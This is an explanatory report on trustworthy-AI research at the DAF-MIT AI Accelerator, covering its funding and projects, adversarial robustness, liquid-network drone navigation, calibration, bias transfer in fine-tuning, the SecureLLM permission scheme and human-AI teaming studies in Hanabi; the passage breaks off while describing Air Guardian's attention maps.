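# Robust, trustworthy and responsible AI research at the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator

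## What is the Accelerator, and who worked on trustworthy AI there?

The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator (the Accelerator) is a research partnership between the United States Department of the Air Force (DAF), which comprises the Air Force and the Space Force, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT hosts it, the Air Force pays for it, and serving Air Force members work in its research teams. Its projects include storm forecasting, scheduling training flights and navigating by the Earth's magnetic field. Some of its funding has gone to a problem these projects share, which is that a machine-learning model (a program that learns its behaviour from examples) may do well in the laboratory but badly in the field, and the person acting on its output may have no way to tell. The Accelerator calls AI that people can depend on "trustworthy AI", and by 2024 it had a project of that name.

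### The agreement, the money and the people

In February 2019 an executive order launched the American AI Initiative, and federal departments drew up AI strategies to match. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (Gadepally, Angelides and colleagues, 2022) describes the Accelerator as one of the Air Force's responses. The trade publication Inside Defense reported that the Air Force and MIT signed a cooperative agreement on 17 May 2019, with the Air Force committing $15 million a year for five years. MIT News, in *MIT and U.S. Air Force sign agreement to launch AI Accelerator*, reported that the Air Force planned to spend approximately $15 million a year and that at least ten projects were expected. That makes about $75 million over the first term, if the Air Force paid all of it. Both reports date from the launch, so they show what the Air Force intended to spend but not how much any one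 project received.

Ten projects, divided into 15 lines of work, came out of a 2019 call for proposals and began in January 2020. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *About* page describes them as three-year projects and puts the total since then at more than 20. In 2024 the partners renewed the agreement for another five years. The Accelerator's announcement of the renewal, *Accelerating Into the Future* (2024), does not mention a sum of money. In the announcement, Colonel Garry Floyd, the Accelerator's Air Force director at the time, counted nearly 500 papers and more than 8,000 citations since the start. The announcement also listed four cases in which the research had helped the Air Force, none of them specifically about making models trustworthy: a scheduling assistant at four flying squadrons, analysis of chat messages at an operations centre, magnetic navigation from inside an aircraft, and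 a test of autonomous flight.

Most projects are staffed in the same way. An MIT principal investigator, normally a professor, directs the research and is responsible for it, often with co-investigators from other MIT groups. Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's federally funded national security research centre, supplies its own lead. An Air Force liaison works in the team and connects it with the military offices that might use the results. These include Air Force units, the Navy and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force announces artificial intelligence research with MIT* reported eleven Airmen in 2019, and the Accelerator's own later figure is "more than 10", so one liaison may cover several projects. Two directors lead the Accelerator. In November 2026 they were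 the roboticist Daniela Rus for MIT and Colonel Mark Weems for the Air Force, according to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator home page.

### What "trustworthy" means here

The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Trustworthy AI* page opens by criticizing current models as often brittle and opaque, and as disappointing when conditions become "dynamic and uncertain". It defines AI as trustworthy if it is safe and secure, accountable, fair and privacy-preserving, explainable, and robust and reliable. The page doesn't define each word separately, but in ordinary use they mean roughly the following.

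A lane-keeping system in a car is safe if it does not steer into oncoming traffic where the road markings have worn away. Face recognition on a phone is secure if a printed photograph of the owner fails to unlock it. Accountability depends more on people than on software. When a bank's program turns down a loan, somebody at the bank must be able to review the decision and answer for it. A voice assistant is fair, in one common sense, if it understands speakers with a regional accent about as well as it understands everyone else. A keyboard app that learns from its users' messages preserves privacy if it never suggests one person's home address to another. An explainable X-ray reader shows the doctor which part of the image led to the diagnosis. A robust road-sign reader still recognises a stop sign in the rain or with a sticker on it, and a reliable one does so month after month.

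"Responsible AI", the phrase more common in military policy, is closely related. *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering* (Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues, 2022), a Lincoln Laboratory paper, defines it as the practice of creating and maintaining systems that are accurate and also have qualities like these, and notes that others call the same thing "trustworthy" or "ethical". The paper's list of qualities is longer than the Accelerator's and includes governability and the promotion of social and environmental well-being. The two terms are easier to use if "trustworthy" refers to the properties of a system and "responsible" to the practice of building, testing and using it so that it has those properties and people remain answerable for it.

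Much of the research relies on a few technical ideas. The first is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Gadepally and colleagues mention image classifiers that fail to recognise a wolf without snow behind it. If nearly every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, a model can use snow as a clue and still score well on test photographs from the same collection. The fault appears only when the model is given a different kind of photograph, such as a wolf in a summer forest. One remedy is better data. ObjectNet, a set of images for testing object recognition, consists of entirely new photographs taken to control for such biases. An Accelerator team added spoken descriptions of more than 50,000 of them.

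The wolf error is accidental, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Soklaski and colleagues explain the search for one as the reverse of ordinary training. An engineer training a model holds the data fixed and adjusts the model to make its errors small, while an attacker, or a tester playing the attacker, holds the model fixed and adjusts the input to make the error large, within a limit on how much the input may change. Robustness covers both accidental and deliberate problems, and a model that copes well with one kind may still fail on the other.

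Since no model is always right, users also need to know when to doubt it. Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, and calibration is how closely those scores match how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about nine in ten of the days to which she gave a 90% chance of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, on its reliability research page *AI Systems Engineering and Reliability Technologies*, calls confidence scores critical for helping users decide when to trust a system. To make the scores more dependable, it uses uncertainty estimation, which covers methods for working out how likely an output is to be wrong.

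Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a model produced its output. Saliency methods, a common family of interpretability tools, score each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. For a photograph, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the image. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) point out that such a map always simplifies what the model does, and that two methods can produce different explanations of the same model and input. A person therefore still has to judge how good a heat map is as evidence of the model's reasons.

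### The Trustworthy AI project

The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Research* page, as it stood in November 2024, has the fullest description of the project. The stated aim was to design decision-support systems, meaning software that advises a person who then decides. These systems were meant to improve on existing ones by being easier to explain, holding up better against distribution shift and malicious manipulation, and supporting human–AI teaming in complex, "mission-critical" settings. In human–AI teaming, people and AI systems share a task and adjust to each other.

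Aleksander Mądry led the project. He is best known for research on adversarial examples and on training models to withstand them. The list names four co-investigators. Asu Ozdaglar works on optimisation and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Pablo Parrilo also works on optimisation and has a background in control theory, where engineers often want a mathematical guarantee that a system will stay within bounds. Antonio Torralba studies computer vision, including what the internal parts of an image-recognition model respond to. Arvind Satyanarayan studies data visualisation and how people use visual tools to make sense of models; he co-wrote *Saliency Cards*. Michael Yee and Vincent Mancuso led the work for Lincoln Laboratory. The Air Force liaison, Nick Chisler, had two other projects on the same list.

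The only source for this roster is one copy of the page, which reached the public web through a university library's proxy server. The official Air Force page on trustworthy AI has almost the same wording about brittle and opaque models, which is good evidence of the project's existence and purpose, but it lists no names.

Neither page has a start or end date for the project, but it probably grew out of the Accelerator's first round of projects. If so, it began some time after January 2020. Besides the original ten projects, the Accelerator mentioned one with the Space Force, one on AI education, one on cyber security and two that it had "spun out" of the first round. In the November 2024 list, the entries on space, education and computer networks account for the first three, which leaves Trustworthy AI and a project on learning from few examples as the likely spin-offs.

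Its parent may be the Robust AI Development Environment, an earlier Accelerator project that Lincoln Laboratory names as its partner on an open-source toolbox for AI research and development. Yee was among the Lincoln Laboratory engineers who introduced the rAI-toolbox, a software library for testing and improving robustness, in 2022. The shared subject makes a connection likely, but it remains a conjecture. The laboratory's page is undated, Trustworthy AI does not appear on it, and the Robust AI Development Environment does not appear on the November 2024 list.

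The project's end is also unclear. By January 2026 it had been removed from the menu of the Air Force's DAF-MIT AI Accelerator site, and it is absent from MIT's July 2026 list. An Air Force page with older text, the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Projects*, still included it in May 2026, most likely because nobody had updated it. The Accelerator gave no reason for the change on any of these pages. The project may have finished on schedule, lost its funding or continued under another heading.

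### Projects with overlapping aims

Three projects on the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Research* page of July 2026 share some of Trustworthy AI's goals, though the Accelerator does not describe any of them as its successor. One of them, Air Guardian, cannot be a successor because it was already running, under its current name, at the same time as Trustworthy AI. In Air Guardian, Daniela Rus and her team are developing software that suggests actions to a human operator, with particular attention to surprises and short-term risks. The project overlaps with Trustworthy AI on human–AI teaming and on performance in unfamiliar conditions.

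Jim Glass, who works on speech and language processing, and Boris Katz, who works on language understanding, lead a project on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In November 2024 the project's entry was about conversational access to information. By July 2026 the entry was titled "Overcoming the Fundamental Problems of LLMs" and listed made-up answers, security leaks and systematic failures on many inputs as weaknesses the team considers fatal. The team is also building a set of questions about maps to test models that can read images, and extending SecureLLM, its method for handling sensitive information. The project overlaps with Trustworthy AI on security, privacy and reliability.

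Julie Shah, who studies collaboration between people and robots, leads the project closest to the explainability side of Trustworthy AI. The project was not on the 2024 list. Its premise is that an explanation works only if it uses terms its reader can use, so the team wants people and machines to refine those terms together over several rounds. The goals are a shared mental model, in which each side can anticipate what the other will do, and "calibrated reliance", in which people rely on the system about as much as its performance justifies. The entry names an Air Force liaison but no Lincoln Laboratory lead, though projects usually have one.

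Fairness is missing from all three descriptions, although it is part of the Accelerator's definition of trustworthy AI.

### How to tell whether a paper is the Accelerator's

To connect the Accelerator with a particular result, readers need the paper's funding statement, because a project list shows only who took part and what they hoped to do. The statement is usually a footnote on the first page or a paragraph of acknowledgements at the end. Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force*, use the standard form. They name the Department of the Air Force Artificial Intelligence Accelerator as sponsor, cite Cooperative Agreement Number FA8750-19-2-1000, and state that the views are their own and should not be read as official Air Force policy. The wording varies a little (the Accelerator's statement of November 2024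 also names the Air Force Research Laboratory), so the agreement number is the most reliable search term.

An Accelerator investigator's name on a robustness paper doesn't show that the Accelerator funded the work, as Mądry's research illustrates. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues set out a widely used method for training robust models, acknowledges support from the National Science Foundation, Google and the Sloan Foundation. It appeared two years before the Accelerator existed. MIT News reported that Singapore's defence science agency funded another of his projects on robustness and explainability in 2020. He was also faculty lead of a separate collaboration on trustworthy AI between Microsoft and MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, which the laboratory describes in *The Collaboration*.

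A paper that passes the test may have received only a little of its support from the Accelerator. Boggust and colleagues, for example, acknowledge it alongside the National Science Foundation and a joint research programme of MIT and IBM. Readers cannot tell from such an acknowledgement how much each sponsor paid, which part of the work the money supported, or whether the researchers would have done the same work without it. The agreement number does not identify the project either, because the Accelerator's projects share it. "Accelerator-funded" therefore means that the Accelerator was a sponsor, perhaps the only one. The test can also miss papers that the Accelerator funded, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a sponsor. A paper without the statement does not count here, even if a member of the Trustworthy AI team wrote it.

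## Can the models be made robust, fair and aware of their own uncertainty?

Ordinary training makes a model good on average, which leaves open how badly it may do on any one input. Soklaski and colleagues, whose work the Accelerator part-funded, write the aim of training as

min over θ of E[ L(fθ(x), y) ]

Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is its correct label, and fθ is the model, whose behaviour depends on its parameters θ (often millions of numbers). The loss L measures how wrong an output is, and E is the average over the data. Training adjusts θ to make this average loss small.

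The search for an adversarial example looks instead for the most damaging change δ to a single input, with θ fixed:

max over δ in Δ of L(fθ(x + δ), y)

Δ is the set of permitted changes, usually every δ no larger than some limit ε. The most popular search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls δ back within the limit if it exceeds ε.

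A linear model shows how small changes can do so much damage. Suppose a model adds up 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and answers "yes" when the total is above zero. One image scores 0.5. An attacker who may shift each input by 0.1 lowers those with positive weights and raises the rest. Each shift takes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 off the score, so a thousand of them lower it to −0.5 and flip the answer. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the score by only about 0.03, so a model can pass a test with noisy images and still fail against an attacker.

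Robust training puts the two searches together:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(fθ(x + δ), y) ]

For every training example, the inner search finds the worst permitted change, and the outer search adjusts the parameters so the model does better on the changed example. This takes a lot of computation, because an inner search of ten steps adds roughly ten passes through the model to each update. It also prepares the model only for the changes in Δ, so a model trained against tiny pixel shifts may still fail in fog. Soklaski and colleagues therefore write the objective more generally, replacing x + δ with any adjustable transformation of the input.

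### Two software libraries

Their paper introduced two open-source libraries. One of them, the rAI-toolbox, handles the searches. It treats the change δ as a small model with its own parameters, so an engineer can look for a worst-case input with nearly the same code that trains a model in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. The engineer can change the limit, the loss or the search method by swapping one component.

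The other library, hydra-zen, helps record each experiment's settings, because a robustness score means little without the value of ε, the number of search steps and the exact model used. It generates configuration files for an existing tool called Hydra, which saves the full settings beside each result and can launch the same experiment under many settings.

Soklaski and colleagues also tested the toolbox itself, since a faulty attack can make a weak model look strong. They checked that general properties held across many automatically generated inputs. For instance, pulling a change back inside the limit twice should give the same result as doing it once.

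In the first of the paper's three demonstrations, the toolbox found small changes that made a standard image classifier mislabel photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In the second, it started from noise and adjusted it until a robust model classified it as a burrito or a black widow spider. The third compared a standard and a robust model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, as ε rose from 0 to 2. These examples show that the software works and is flexible. But the team took its robust models from an earlier project, so it did not run the min-max training that the toolbox supports. It also did not measure whether engineers work faster with the libraries, or test them on data other than images.

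It is unclear whether anyone still maintains MIT's *rAI-toolbox* (2023). Its GitHub page has a 2023 copyright notice and an Accelerator funding statement, neither of which is evidence of recent work. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 other tools and found that only five had received a change to their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. They estimated that the median time before a tool became inactive was about 3.4 years. Soklaski and colleagues had named Foolbox, CleverHans and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as alternatives, but only IBM's was still active. An inactive library may still run well, but an engineer should check that it works with current versions of PyTorch before relying on it.

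### Flying a drone out of the woods

Conditions also change without any attacker. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to fly a camera drone to a target in a wood, then moved the target to places that were not in the training data. The Accelerator was one of several sponsors, including Schmidt Futures and Boeing.

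A liquid network is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries an internal state from one camera frame to the next. In the basic version each neuron's state x follows the equation

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

where τ is a fixed time constant, A is a learned constant, and f is a learned function of the neuron's inputs and current state. The first term pulls the state back towards zero and the second pushes it towards A. Because f appears in the first term, the input alters how quickly the neuron reacts. If τ is one second, the neuron's memory fades over about one second when f is 0, but over 0.2 seconds when f is 4. Hence "liquid".

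The team tested two variants. The neural circuit policy (NCP) solves the equation numerically and has sparse wiring modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) is faster because it replaces the solver with a formula that approximates the solution.

A human pilot flew the training flights, and the networks learned to copy the pilot's commands from the images. The team varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the images, and made extra sequences by cropping photographs more and more tightly, so that the target seemed to come closer. In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair and had to come within 2 metres and keep the chair centred for 10 seconds. Each network flew the drone 40 times in each of four places: the wood used for training, a neighbouring part of that wood, a campus lawn, and a brick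 patio with other chairs, some of them red.

The comparison models were the LSTM, a long-established recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers; ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE, which also model time as continuous; and the TCN, which looks for patterns across a stretch of frames.

| Network | Training wood | Nearby wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
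| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the training wood, CfC and the LSTM differed by only one successful flight. On the patio, CfC succeeded 27 times and the LSTM 11, a gap too large to be explained by chance variation between flights. On the lawn, however, the LSTM succeeded 25 times and NCP, the other liquid variant, 23, so Chahine and colleagues are not quite right that both liquid variants outperformed the other models.

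The models differed more when the drone started farther away. From 20 metres, twice the usual distance, CfC reached the chair in nine flights out of ten, NCP in five and ODE-RNN in one, while the other three models never reached it. From 30 metres, CfC succeeded twice and NCP once. On a course of three chairs, CfC finished 14 of 20 runs (70%), compared with 30% for the LSTM, though a hand-written rule decided when the drone should move on to the next chair.

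The team offers a causal explanation, arguing that a liquid network learns that the chair's position drives the pilot's commands and that the trees merely happen to be there. Earlier theoretical work links the equation to a family of causal models, and maps of what the networks' image layers responded to are consistent with this explanation. The flights themselves show which network succeeded but not why. The team flew one final model of each type, so the results don't show how much performance would vary with retraining. They also left out large pre-trained vision models, which they judged too demanding for a drone's onboard computer.

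In 2024 Quach, Chahine and colleagues extended the method in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*. They trained liquid networks only on simulated indoor flights to single targets, and a real drone then followed multi-step routes outdoors. The liquid part had 34 neurons, and the LSTM they used for comparison was about 25 times its size. Sharing a method does not establish who funded the work, so this result does not count as the Accelerator's. *LNN-Fly* (2026) addresses obstacle avoidance when a drone's timing is mismatched. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), a comparison of liquid and other recurrent networks, lists scaling to very large datasets and stress testing in rapidly changing environments as work still to do.

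### Knowing when to doubt the answer

The drone networks output a velocity but no estimate of how reliable it is. A network that has identified the wrong chair as its target therefore gives commands in the same form as one that has identified the right chair. A confidence score would help if it were calibrated.

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 aerial photographs of buildings into damaged and intact. It gives 600 of its answers 95% confidence, but only 480 of those (80%) are right, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. It gives the other 400 answers 70% confidence, and 280 of those (70%) are right, so this group is perfectly calibrated. Researchers call the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the photographs, the expected calibration error. Here it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points. An analyst who accepts every answer given at 95% confidence and checks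 the rest by hand would expect about 30 mistakes among the 600 she accepts, but she would get 120.

An engineer could fix this model's calibration on photographs like these by making it display 80% wherever it now displays 95%, but its answers would be no better. The fix might also fail after a distribution shift. If the next batch comes from a different city and the model is right only 60% of the time in the first group, the corrected score is 20 points too high.

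Little Accelerator-funded work is available to compare with this arithmetic. Neither the toolbox paper nor the drone paper measures calibration. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's reliability project, which has analysed models that assess building damage, uses uncertainty estimation, but the laboratory gives no results for those methods, and its collaboration with the Accelerator is not funding. The Accelerator's July 2026 project list includes a project on interpreting satellite and other remote-sensing images. According to its description, current models may fall short where users need quantitative estimates of uncertainty, but the description offers no tested method. Other Accelerator-funded papers may go further, though the project descriptions do not identify any.

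### How a bias survives retraining

Fairness has also received little attention, and no project on the July 2026 list names it as an aim. The most relevant Accelerator-funded paper comes from Mądry's group and was also funded by the National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and Open Philanthropy. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) studied fine-tuning, in which an engineer takes a model that someone else has trained on a large dataset and adapts it to a new task with a small one. Fine-tuning is common because it usually works much better than training from scratch on the small dataset. They tested whether using a carefully balanced small dataset also removes the original model's biases.

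Fine-tuning often fails to remove a bias the original model learned, and a linear model shows why. Each fine-tuning step changes the weights only in directions that occur in the new data. Suppose the original model gave a large weight to a yellow square in the corner of an image. If no image in the new dataset has a yellow square, that input is always zero, and so is every update to its weight. The weight stays the same after fine-tuning, so a yellow square in a later image will still affect the model's prediction.

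Salman and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment. They added yellow squares to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a model, and fine-tuned it on a range of clean datasets. Adding the square to test images caused errors on the new tasks. The effect was stronger when they retrained only the model's last layer than when they let every layer change. The number of dog pictures with the square made no clear difference.

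They found the same thing with faces. They trained a model to tell young from old on 10,000 pictures in which 80% of the old faces were male and 80% of the young faces were female. Then they fine-tuned it on women only, half of them young and half old. The model still leaned towards "old" for men. When they retrained only the last layer, it did so even after fine-tuning on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age.

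The team had exaggerated that imbalance on purpose, but ordinary ImageNet models also have biases, such as associating a yellow circle with tennis balls. A yellow circle still skewed these models' answers after they were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, but it did not affect models trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

When the team spread yellow squares evenly across the new dataset, so that the square no longer predicted anything, fine-tuning every layer removed the bias, but fine-tuning only the last layer, which takes less computation, did not. The size of the problem also depends on the model. With every layer retrained, the other network designs the team tried were less affected by the yellow square than its main one. Only the face experiment deals with fairness between groups of people, so the paper is more about how biases persist than about fair treatment.

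### Matching a language model to its user's permissions

Fine-tuning is also the basis of *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024), a method for language models that handle restricted information. A model can leak anything in its training data, and instructions not to reveal it are easy to get around. An organisation could train a separate model for every combination of permissions, but ten restricted collections would require 1,023 models, while SecureLLM would need only ten add-ons. The Accelerator is one of many sponsors listed in the paper.

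Each add-on, or adapter, is a small set of extra weights trained on one collection while the main model stays frozen. When a user logs in, the system loads only the adapters that match the user's permissions. In the better of the two versions, it then runs the model once per adapter for every word it writes. Each run scores every possible next word, and the system keeps each word's highest score across the runs. This suits the task because usually only one collection is relevant at a time, so its adapter gives a confident score and the others do not. The drawback is that a user with five permissions needs five runs per word.

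The paper calls the result provably secure in the sense that no prompt can extract a collection's contents for a user without access, because that user's model never learned from the collection. The proof assumes that the ordinary access controls work and that the main model contains no secret information. The method does not stop an authorised user from passing on an answer, and it does not address made-up or biased answers. The frozen main model may bring biases with it, if what Salman and colleagues found in images also holds for text.

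Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested whether the combined model is still useful by having it turn English questions into database queries. They built three small databases on unrelated topics, and some questions needed two or three of them at once. No adapter had been trained on such questions. The score was the number of edits needed to correct the query, divided by the size of the correct query, so 0 is perfect. The table gives average scores for all the questions, then for versions that ChatGPT had reworded, and then for versions with meaningless column names.

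| Method | Original | Reworded | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureLLM, highest word score | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| SecureLLM, strongest adapter response | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| PEM Addition (earlier method) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| LoraHub (earlier method) | 1.88 | 2.06 | 1.76 |
| One model trained on all three databases, but not on questions that span them (insecure) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
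| One model trained on the spanning questions as well (insecure) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

SecureLLM clearly beat the earlier ways of combining adapters, although the team left out LoraHub's second stage, which needs extra training for each combination. It performed about as well as the insecure model trained on all three databases but not on questions spanning them, doing better on the original questions and slightly worse on the other two sets. The insecure model that was also trained on the spanning questions did far better than SecureLLM.

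Those numbers do not mean that the queries worked. On the original questions that spanned databases, the insecure model with no training on such questions got at most 1.7% exactly right, and the authors give no accuracy figures for SecureLLM. They used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and say that a practical system would need a much stronger one. They ran these tests with access to all three databases enabled, so the security claim is based on the system's design and not on tests of attempted break-ins.

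In March 2025 Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues presented a follow-up, also titled *SecureLLM*, that uses the adapters to detect leaks. If a passage is much more probable under the model with a collection's adapter than under the plain model, it probably draws on that collection. They tested this on the database questions and on fan fiction set in the worlds of Harry Potter, Marvel and DC Comics. Given one passage from the protected collection and one from elsewhere, the detector picked out the protected one 98% to 100% of the time, compared with 64% to 92% for a standard word-frequency method and 50% for guessing. The protected passages came from the same collections as the training text, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would catch a leaker who paraphrases.

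The slides *Provably secure LLMs* (Barbu, 2025), by one of SecureLLM's authors, describe SecureLLM as part of the Accelerator and list questions about documents and maps as the next steps. The project led by Katz, an author of both SecureLLM papers, and Glass, an author of neither, has taken up both the security work and the maps. Its map questions require a model to read symbols and spatial layout. The team is testing leading image-reading models, but the project description gives no scores yet.

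In *Securing Intelligence*, a separate Accelerator-funded report, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for running language models on networks with no outside connection. This keeps sensitive data away from cloud providers, but it does not separate colleagues with different permissions on the same network, which is the problem SecureLLM addresses.

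## Can people understand these systems and work with them?

An accurate, well-calibrated model can still be a poor partner, because a team's results also depend on how the person uses the model's output. Suppose a model sorts 100 photographs and gets 90 right. An analyst who over-relies on it accepts every answer and passes on ten mistakes, while one who under-relies on it distrusts its answers, redoes all 100 by hand and gains nothing from it. People may also be unable to interpret a model's behavior. Human teammates constantly infer each other's intentions from their actions, but a model trained without people may follow conventions that no person would guess.

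### Playing Hanabi with a machine

Researchers often use Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to study unreadable habits. The players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Each player sees her partner's hand but not her own. On her turn she plays a card, discards one, or spends one of the team's few hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one number in her partner's hand. The game ends if the players play three wrong cards. The score is the sum of the top cards on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25. Since hints are scarce, players read extra meaning into them. If a partner points out a single red card just when the red stack needs one, she probably wants it played.

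Programs can develop such conventions too. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error to earn a reward, in this case the score. Agents that practise only with copies of themselves often develop conventions that other agents don't share. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that agents trained in separate runs scored barely above zero when paired with each other.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, tested whether people would work better with a learned agent designed to avoid private codes. Two authors were affiliated with the Accelerator, but the funding statement lists only a separate Air Force contract, so the study counts as evidence from outside the Accelerator.

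The learned agent, Other-Play, was trained to play with partners it had never met. It averaged 24.1 points with a copy of itself and 22.5 with unfamiliar AI partners. The alternative, SmartBot, follows rules written by a programmer and averaged 23.0 points with a copy of itself. Twenty-nine adults played three games with each agent without knowing which was which, and the researchers varied which agent came first.

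The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71), though a study of this size could have missed a modest difference. But participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and even judged it the better player. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

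The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play, the learned agent, lower than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Novices rated the two agents similarly after individual games, so an MIT article, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, overstated the result when it reported that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide largely by recognising familiar situations, which is hard to do with an unpredictable partner. Some players found Other-Play undemanding only because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

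### Predicting which partners people will like

If high scores do not make an agent a welcome partner, its designers need another goal. Asking people for feedback throughout training is usually impractical because the agent needs so many games. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for measures that predict people's ratings but can be calculated without people. The same Air Force contract funded this study, so it is also outside evidence.

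The team first had a large pool of agents play each other, 125 games per pairing. Then 241 people each played four games with one of eight agents and four with another. The researchers discarded the first game with each agent as practice. They added up the answers to six questions about trust, predictability and similar qualities to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. The table shows how some of the measures correlated with that rating. One of the eight agents moved at random, so the researchers also calculated the correlations without it.

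| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| How closely partners' moves are linked (instantaneous coordination) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Score with its human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

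Without the random agent, the score with a human partner accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation), and the best measure accounts for about 11%. The study had many participants, but most of the measures have just one value per agent, so the correlations rest on only seven or eight different values. Removing a single agent changes them a great deal.

An agent's obvious mistakes seem to matter to people. Participants could press a button when a move looked questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed a played card came after the agent played a card that the information available to it showed was unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often lowers the rating by nine points. But only the random agent did this more than about 0.5% of the time, so the estimate goes beyond the data.

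Two other results differ from those of 2021. Agents trained by off-belief learning, which discourages reliance on unexplained conventions, received some of the highest ratings, so people do not reject partners simply because they are learned. SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable ratings, whereas the 2021 participants clearly preferred SmartBot. The researchers nevertheless describe this result as agreeing with their earlier study. One possible reason for the difference is that the 2021 participants were mostly experienced players, who disliked Other-Play most.

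### From a card game to a military crew

Military crews train together for months, can talk, and may die if the team fails, while Hanabi players spend about an hour with an unfamiliar partner and the stakes are limited to a slightly smaller gift card. Siu and colleagues chose the game because its restrictions remove other influences on people's opinion of an agent, such as its voice or manner of speaking. If score alone does not determine how people feel about a partner in such a simple setting, it is unlikely to do so in a more complex one.

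That is a good reason to measure acceptance separately from performance, but these particular measures may not apply to other settings. Siu and colleagues point out that varied moves help in Hanabi, while a factory worker may want a machine that does exactly the same thing every time. The short sessions may also make learned agents look worse than they would to a crew. Experienced Hanabi players normally agree on conventions beforehand and discuss the game afterwards, but the experiments allowed neither. However, a crew consists of experts, and in 2021 the experts were harder to please than the other participants.

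Researchers outside the Accelerator have begun to measure cooperation in more varied settings. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires, one about how cooperative a partner seems and one about the sense of being a team. They tested both with 409 people across a card game, work with a language model and a decision-support system. The questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones, which supports using people's ratings as evidence. The ratings do not show whether a highly rated partner makes a team safer.

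### Air Guardian

The Accelerator's own research on teaming includes Air Guardian, a system that can take over from a pilot. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which compares where the pilot is looking with what a neural network is responding to. The Accelerator, Boeing, the Office of Naval Research and a Swedish foundation funded the work.

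The guardian is a liquid network of the CfC type that learned to fly by copying experts. A method called VisualBackProp works out which pixels it responds to. For each pixel X, the method calculates

score(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ over paths (product of the activations along the path)

where c is a constant, γ(X) is the pixel's value, and the paths run from that pixel through the network's image layers. A path adds much to the score only if every connection along it is active. The scores together form the guardian's attention map, and an eye tracker supplies the pilot's gaze.

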